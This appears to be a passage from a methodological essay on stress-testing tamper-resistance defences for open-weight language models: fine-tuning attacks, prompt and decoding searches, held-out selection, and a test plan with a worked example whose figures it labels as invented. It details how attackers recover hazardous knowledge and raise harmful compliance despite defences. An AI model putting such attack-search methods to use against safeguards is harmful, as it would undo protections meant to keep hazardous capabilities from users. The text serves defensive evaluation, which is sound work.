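The original RepNoise code used greedy decoding, while Qi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9 in their own version of the test. They found that the defended model was about as vulnerable as the undefended one. This result can't be attributed to temperature alone, because they also replaced the fine-tuning software and corrected the loss calculation. The original code had trained the model on the prompts and on padding, the filler tokens that make texts equally long, as well as on the answers.

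They also set top-p to 0.6, which made their sampling less random than it would have been at the same temperature without that limit. In the two-token example, "Sorry" has a probability of 90% at temperature 0.9, so this limit would remove "Sure". Some attacks still succeeded when they kept the original code and greedy decoding but shuffled the attack data, so sampling was not necessary to break the defence. Measuring the effect of sampling would require generating replies from the same attacked weights with both decoding settings and grading them with the same judge.

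## How can the worst case be estimated fairly?

A fair worst-case estimate is the highest score that a specified attacker could reach using one test setting for every question. The best of many scores is partly luck, so the researcher should use some questions to choose the setting and report its score on the others. Running the same search for the best setting on an undefended model, and on a model that never saw the hazardous data, shows how much of the score is recovered knowledge.

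### What an attacker can choose

Someone who has downloaded a model controls nearly everything in the evaluation harness. They can drop the chat template, add solved examples, let the model reason before answering or take a vote over several samples. The worst case is therefore the highest score from any single setting, because a low score in the default format gives no protection if another format gives a high one.

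Picking the best setting separately for each question, by contrast, requires the answer key. Like success in *k*, it also inflates scores on multiple-choice questions. With 20 settings, a model that only guessed would get credit for nearly every question.

WMDP is public, so attackers have the answers to some questions. They can try 20 settings on it, keep the best one and use it for questions whose answers they don't know. A fair test follows the same procedure. It can also include rules that combine several settings without the answer key, such as taking the most common answer across five prompts.

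Compliance tests are a partial exception, since an attacker can see a refusal and try another setting. To measure how much this helps, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, ran 96 settings of an attack that needs no fine-tuning against TAR and against SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin a model's general abilities. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. For results that combine several settings, a request counts as a success if any of them worked.

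| Test and defence | One random setting | One setting chosen on separate prompts | Five settings chosen on separate prompts | All 96 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5 | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 4 | 58 | 69 | 73 |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 4 | 84 | 95 | 96 |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 5 | 8 | 90 | 93 |

TAR's score on BeaverTails is 6% for an attacker who chooses one setting in advance and 26% for one who tries all 96 on every request. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that the full search may overstate the strength of a single attack. It also gives the judge 96 chances to misclassify a harmless reply as harmful. But relying on one setting can badly understate the risk. In the HarmBench row, the chosen setting worked on 8% of requests, while five settings chosen the same way reached 90%. A compliance test should therefore report both the best single setting and the result of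 a stated number of tries.

### Maximum or average?

#### Averages over attacks

TAR's main published result is an average over 28 fine-tuning attacks, so it gives little weight to the two that largely succeeded. Both used low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights). Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks on the biology safeguard were variations of the same fine-tuning on one dataset, and the other eight used three more datasets. The average therefore mostly describes one kind of attack.

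The average score depends on which attacks researchers include. In a hypothetical set of 28 attacks, if two reach 65% and the other 26 reach 27%, the average is 29.7%, barely above guessing. If ten reach 65% and the other 18 reach 27%, the average is 40.6%. An attacker gets 65% with the best attack in both cases. Attackers don't pick their methods at random from a researcher's list, so an average over that list does not estimate what they would achieve.

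#### Averages over random seeds

A single attack result can also be misleading. When Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks on TAR with five random seeds each, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, although the highest published score for any of them was about 45%. The published scores fell within the range of the new runs, so they were genuine results of attacks whose outcomes vary widely. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025) also found that the same attack on TAR succeeded from some starting points and failed from others.

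The original RepNoise attacks did not vary between runs because the code never shuffled the attack data. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack with five seeds. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful runs scored almost the same as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat model. The original results fell within the range of the new results.

An attacker can rerun a failed attack and use public questions to see which run worked. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The best run is therefore a realistic outcome, and a few failures are weak evidence against a successful one. After five consecutive failures, the 95% upper limit on the attack's success rate is still 45%, and it takes 29 consecutive failures to bring that limit below 10%.

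#### What averages are good for

The average over common kinds of harmless fine-tuning is still a reasonable measure of accidental damage, because someone who fine-tunes a model for harmless work is not searching for the most dangerous result. An average over attacks can also indicate how much searching an attacker would need to do, so Hossain and colleagues report one alongside the maximum. After tampering, Qwen3-4B's worst-case StrongREJECT score was 0.85, close to its base version's 0.89, but its average over malicious attacks was 0.76, clearly below the base version's 0.84.

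A further kind of average covers the course of an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, argue that a defence that holds for 400 steps is much better than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful. They test a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and calculate

resistance at step *t* = (1 − hazard accuracy) × general accuracy

They then average this over the whole run, so a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time.

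The TAR model came last of 11 models on this measure. Its average safety was 0.917, which corresponds to a hazard accuracy of about 8%. Guessing would give 25%, so many of its answers were probably unreadable, and the safety figure is weak evidence of how much hazardous knowledge it had. Its low general accuracy, 0.144, correctly lowered its overall score. But a safe, broken model and a capable, hazardous one can get similar overall scores, and the score does not show how hazardous the model was at its worst point in the run. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack. Since an attacker can stop at any step and keep that version, a worst-case test should score the intermediate versions too.

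#### Narrower claims

A defence can be useful without resisting every attacker. Qi and colleagues compare defences to safes, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly claim that a model resists a stated kind of fine-tuning up to a stated number of steps, if evaluators have searched hard for successful attacks within those limits.

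Hossain and colleagues, for example, tuned a defence called Booster against an attack limited to 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. They then searched again for the attack settings that worked best against the tuned defence. On Qwen3-8B, Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score after this limited attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, the score was still at least 0.82 with every defence they tuned in this way. Averaging the two results would hide both the protection against the limited attack and the high score after the full-strength one, so it is better to report the maximum score for each attacker.

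### What TamperBench's maximum covers

Hossain and colleagues' StrongREJECT scores, which were above 0.74 for all 21 models, are maximums of this kind. Their toolkit, TamperBench, ran nine attacks on each model. For all but one attack, an automatic search ran 40 trials with different training settings. The exception, an attack on internal representations, took too much compute to search, so it used one fixed configuration. The reported score comes from the most harmful trial among those that lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by no more than a tenth.

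The search covered three prompt templates but no few-shot examples, reasoning settings or sampling settings, which an attacker also controls. A search that varied these too could find higher scores. The paper does not state the temperature. Casper and colleagues list sensitivity to elicitation (how the test draws out an ability) among the problems that toolkits for tampering evaluation have not fully solved.

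The maximum could also be slightly too high, because the paper does not describe rescoring the winning trial on new prompts. Each model had up to 321 trials across the nine attacks. If all the trials were independent and had the same true score, the highest measured score would be about 2.9 standard errors too high. Even with a standard error of 0.03, that would be only 0.09, so luck cannot explain why every model looks harmful.

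The limit on lost accuracy is a bigger problem for TAR. Hossain and colleagues compare each tampered model with the same model before tampering, and the released TAR model started at only 18% accuracy. A tampered version could stay within the limit at about 16%, which is lower than the accuracy at which they doubted that Qwen3-8B could help an attacker. TAR's worst score of 0.76 may therefore come from a model no more useful than that one, unless the attack restored its accuracy. Measuring lost accuracy against the undefended model would avoid this problem.

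### How a maximum turns chance into hazard

Suppose a model guesses on every question, so that its true accuracy is 25% under every setting. Each measured score will still be a little above or below 25%, and the highest will be above it. If the scores vary independently, the expected maximum is roughly

expected best = *p* + *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the true accuracy, *n* is the number of questions, and *c* is the expected maximum when one value is drawn from a standard normal distribution for each setting. For 20 settings, *c* is 1.87. The table gives the expected best score, in per cent, for tests of three sizes.

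| Settings tried | 1,273 questions (WMDP biology) | 408 questions (WMDP chemistry) | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 26.4 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 27.3 | 29.0 | 33.1 |
| 100 | 28.0 | 30.4 | 35.9 |

Trying 20 settings adds only about 2 points on the full biology test, but it adds 8 on 100 questions, a common size for a quick evaluation. A researcher could easily mistake the resulting 33% for partial recovery when the model is only guessing.

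These figures are close to an upper limit for the number of settings shown. Two prompts often lead a model to the same answers, so their scores are correlated. If every pair of settings had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation would be half as large. The inflation also shrinks when one setting is much better than the others, because that setting would have the highest score without any luck.

The same problem affects rankings of ordinary models. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the two leading scores out of 173 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, were 0.9 points too high, at 79.2% each. Across 14 benchmarks, it estimates that the top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. This inflation falls with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. For 20 independent settings at 25% accuracy, keeping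 it below one point would take about 6,500 questions, five times as many as WMDP's biology test has.

Choosing the highest-scoring prompt inflates the measured score, just as choosing the highest-scoring model does. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote a prompt and kept the version with the highest score. On held-out questions, the measured advantage of the winning rewrites shrank by about as much as a model of random noise predicted.

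The bias arises even though the model's weights stay the same throughout the search. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it comes from using the same data for selection and evaluation, even if the model has learned nothing from that data. Keeping the questions secret does not remove the bias, because a private test is just as noisy as a public one.

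### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

The simplest remedy is to divide the questions at random into two halves. The researcher tries every setting on one half, picks the highest-scoring one and reports its score on the other half. That way, lucky results on the first half don't inflate the reported score.

Using only half of WMDP's biology questions makes the estimate less precise. At 50% accuracy, the standard error rises from 1.4 points to about 2.0. Swapping the halves, repeating the search and averaging the two results recovers most of the lost precision. If the two searches pick different settings, the average describes the whole procedure of searching for a setting and then using the best one found, which is also what matters for an attacker.

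On average, held-out selection slightly underestimates the best setting's true score, because the setting that wins on the first half may not be the best one overall. The ordinary maximum overestimates that score on average, so publishing both figures gives a reasonable range for it.

Xu and colleagues also offer a correction that uses all the questions. It repeatedly draws a smaller sample of questions, finds the top scorer on that sample and measures how much higher it scores there than on the full test. It then scales down the average excess to account for the full test's larger size and subtracts the result from the top score. They checked the correction on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on one half of each benchmark and rescoring them on the other, over 200 random splits. It reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It is a good option for small tests, where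 losing half the questions does the most harm.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a more elaborate version for prompts and decoding settings. They fix a shortlist of candidates, then split a separate pool of questions in two many times. In each split, they use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and they average the results across splits. Their confidence intervals account for the uncertainty in the selection.

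The default weights are too even for a worst-case test. Each candidate's weight is proportional to exp(score/τ), with τ set to 1 and scores running from 0 to 1. If one prompt scores 0.60 and another 0.30, they get weights of 57% and 43%, so the result is close to a plain average, whereas an attacker would use the better prompt every time. A much smaller τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring candidate, but which candidate that is then varies more from one split to the next.

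Whichever method a researcher uses, questions are no longer held out once their scores influence the search. For example, a researcher who looks at the scores on the held-out half, adds a new prompt and tries again has made those questions part of the selection.

### Which models need the same search?

Recovery compares the scores of the undefended, defended and attacked models, so all three need the same search over prompts, few-shot examples and decoding settings. Each model should use the setting that gives it the highest score, because a template that raises one model's score can lower another's.

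Running the same search on a model trained without the hazardous data gives a baseline score without that knowledge. This baseline may be well above the 25% expected from guessing. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, for example, scored about 40% on the full biology test with the options visible, partly through shortcuts. Comparing an attacked model with a filtered model, rather than with guessing, avoids counting most of those shortcuts as hazardous knowledge.

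This control is most informative if the researcher attacks it as well. The attack data may teach new facts, and attacking a model that started without those facts shows how much the data teaches. If the attacked control scores 45% and the attacked defended model scores 59%, the attack data alone is unlikely to explain the 14-point difference.

That inference can fail because models with equally little knowledge can learn at different speeds. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing how a network's weights represent a function can alter how quickly fine-tuning changes the network, even when its output and information stay the same. The paper constructs a model that contains no information about the target, by either of two measures, yet recovers in a single training step. The order of the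 training data can also change the recovery time. A defended model could therefore relearn faster than the control without having kept any hidden knowledge. The two models should share an architecture and as much of their training as possible, and the researcher should compare them at several points in the attack.

Training such a control from scratch is too expensive for most evaluators. An existing pair of filtered and unfiltered models can at least show how the chosen settings affect a model trained without the data, although the scores will not transfer exactly to a model of another size. An options-only test of the attacked model is a cheaper partial substitute that detects shortcuts but not what the model learned from the attack data.

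### A test plan

The table sets out a plan for a multiple-choice hazard test. The researcher should finalize the list of settings before seeing any results, since each added setting makes the search larger.

| Part of the test | What to run | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | State the data, training steps, computing budget, tools and number of tries | The limits, and which attacks they exclude |
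| Attacks | Each kind of attack within those limits, with at least five seeds and several saved versions per run | Every run's score, with the maximum, the average and the share of runs that succeeded |
| Prompts | Plain text and the chat template, with and without the start token, plus the attack data's own format; no examples and off-topic examples | The exact prompts, including special tokens |
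| Answers | Letter scoring, written answers and, as a separate test, hidden options; answers with and without reasoning; greedy decoding and a majority vote over samples | The scorer, token limits, temperature, top-p, number of samples and share of unreadable replies |
| Selection | Choose the attack run and test setting on one half of the questions and score them on the other, then swap | Both the ordinary maximum and the held-out score, with standard errors |
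| Comparison models | The same search on the undefended model, the defended model before the attack, and a model trained without the data, before and after the attack | Every model's score in every setting |
| Fluency and ability | Harmless questions in the winning format and a general test, compared with the undefended model | Perplexity, repetition, refusals and general accuracy |

Some combinations in the table don't make sense. For example, temperature does not affect letter scoring. Scores with the answer options hidden need a separate maximum because they are usually lower and may cover different questions.

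The fluency check is needed because a broken model can score too high on a compliance test and too low on a knowledge test. The researcher should measure repetition as well as perplexity, because text that repeats one phrase is easy to predict and perplexity alone can miss this kind of damage.

Publishing the settings matters because other researchers cannot reconstruct them from a score. *Position* (2025), a paper on weaknesses in safety evaluations, notes that tokenizers, chat templates and the numerical precision of the weights are not standardised, and researchers often fail to report them clearly. Others must then work hard to reproduce the original setup before they can compare results.

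### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests a defended model on 1,273 multiple-choice questions with the options visible. The researcher assumes an attacker who can fine-tune for up to 1,000 steps and try five times. The researcher picks five test settings in advance and uses 637 of the questions to choose among them. All the scores below are invented percentages, and the attacked columns show the best of the five runs.

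| Setting | Undefended | Defended | Defended, then attacked | Trained without the data | Trained without the data, then attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, letter scoring | 70 | 25 | 41 | 33 | 36 |
| Plain text with start token, letter scoring | 72 | 34 | 48 | 34 | 38 |
| Chat template, written answer | 69 | 44 | 57 | 35 | 42 |
| Chat template, five law examples, written answer | 71 | 46 | 61 | 36 | 44 |
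| Chat template, reasoning, written answer | 73 | 43 | 59 | 37 | 46 |
| **Winning setting on the other 636 questions** | **72** | **44** | **59** | **35** | **45** |

In the default format, the attacked model scores 41% and recovery is (41 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 0.36. On the held-out questions, with each model's winning setting, it scores 59% and recovery is (59 − 44)/(72 − 44), or 0.54. The default format therefore understates the hazard by 18 points. The attacked model's ordinary maximum of 61% is 2 points above its held-out score, so luck in choosing the setting made little difference.

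The undefended model scores 37 points more than the model trained without the data, and the defended model scores 9 points more before any attack. About a quarter of the hazardous knowledge was therefore available to anyone who changed the prompt. The attack also raises the score of the model trained without the data from 35% to 45%, so some of the attack's effect probably comes from new learning or better test-taking. After the attack, the defended model scores 59%, which is still 14 points above that 45%, or about five standard errors. This suggests that the defended model had kept knowledge that the attack made usable.

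With the law examples in the prompt, the five attack runs scored 61%, 58%, 33%, 31% and 29% on the first half of the questions. Their average is 42%, but an attacker would keep one of the two runs that clearly worked. The runs that scored 31% and 29% also gave garbled answers to harmless questions, so they are poor evidence that the defence held. The best run passed the fluency check and had 63% accuracy on a general test, compared with 66% for the undefended model.

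The researcher could then report that an attacker with 1,000 steps and five tries can get a fluent model that answers 59% of new questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 55% to 63%. This result covers only the attacks and settings the researcher tried, so a better attack or prompt could still raise the score.
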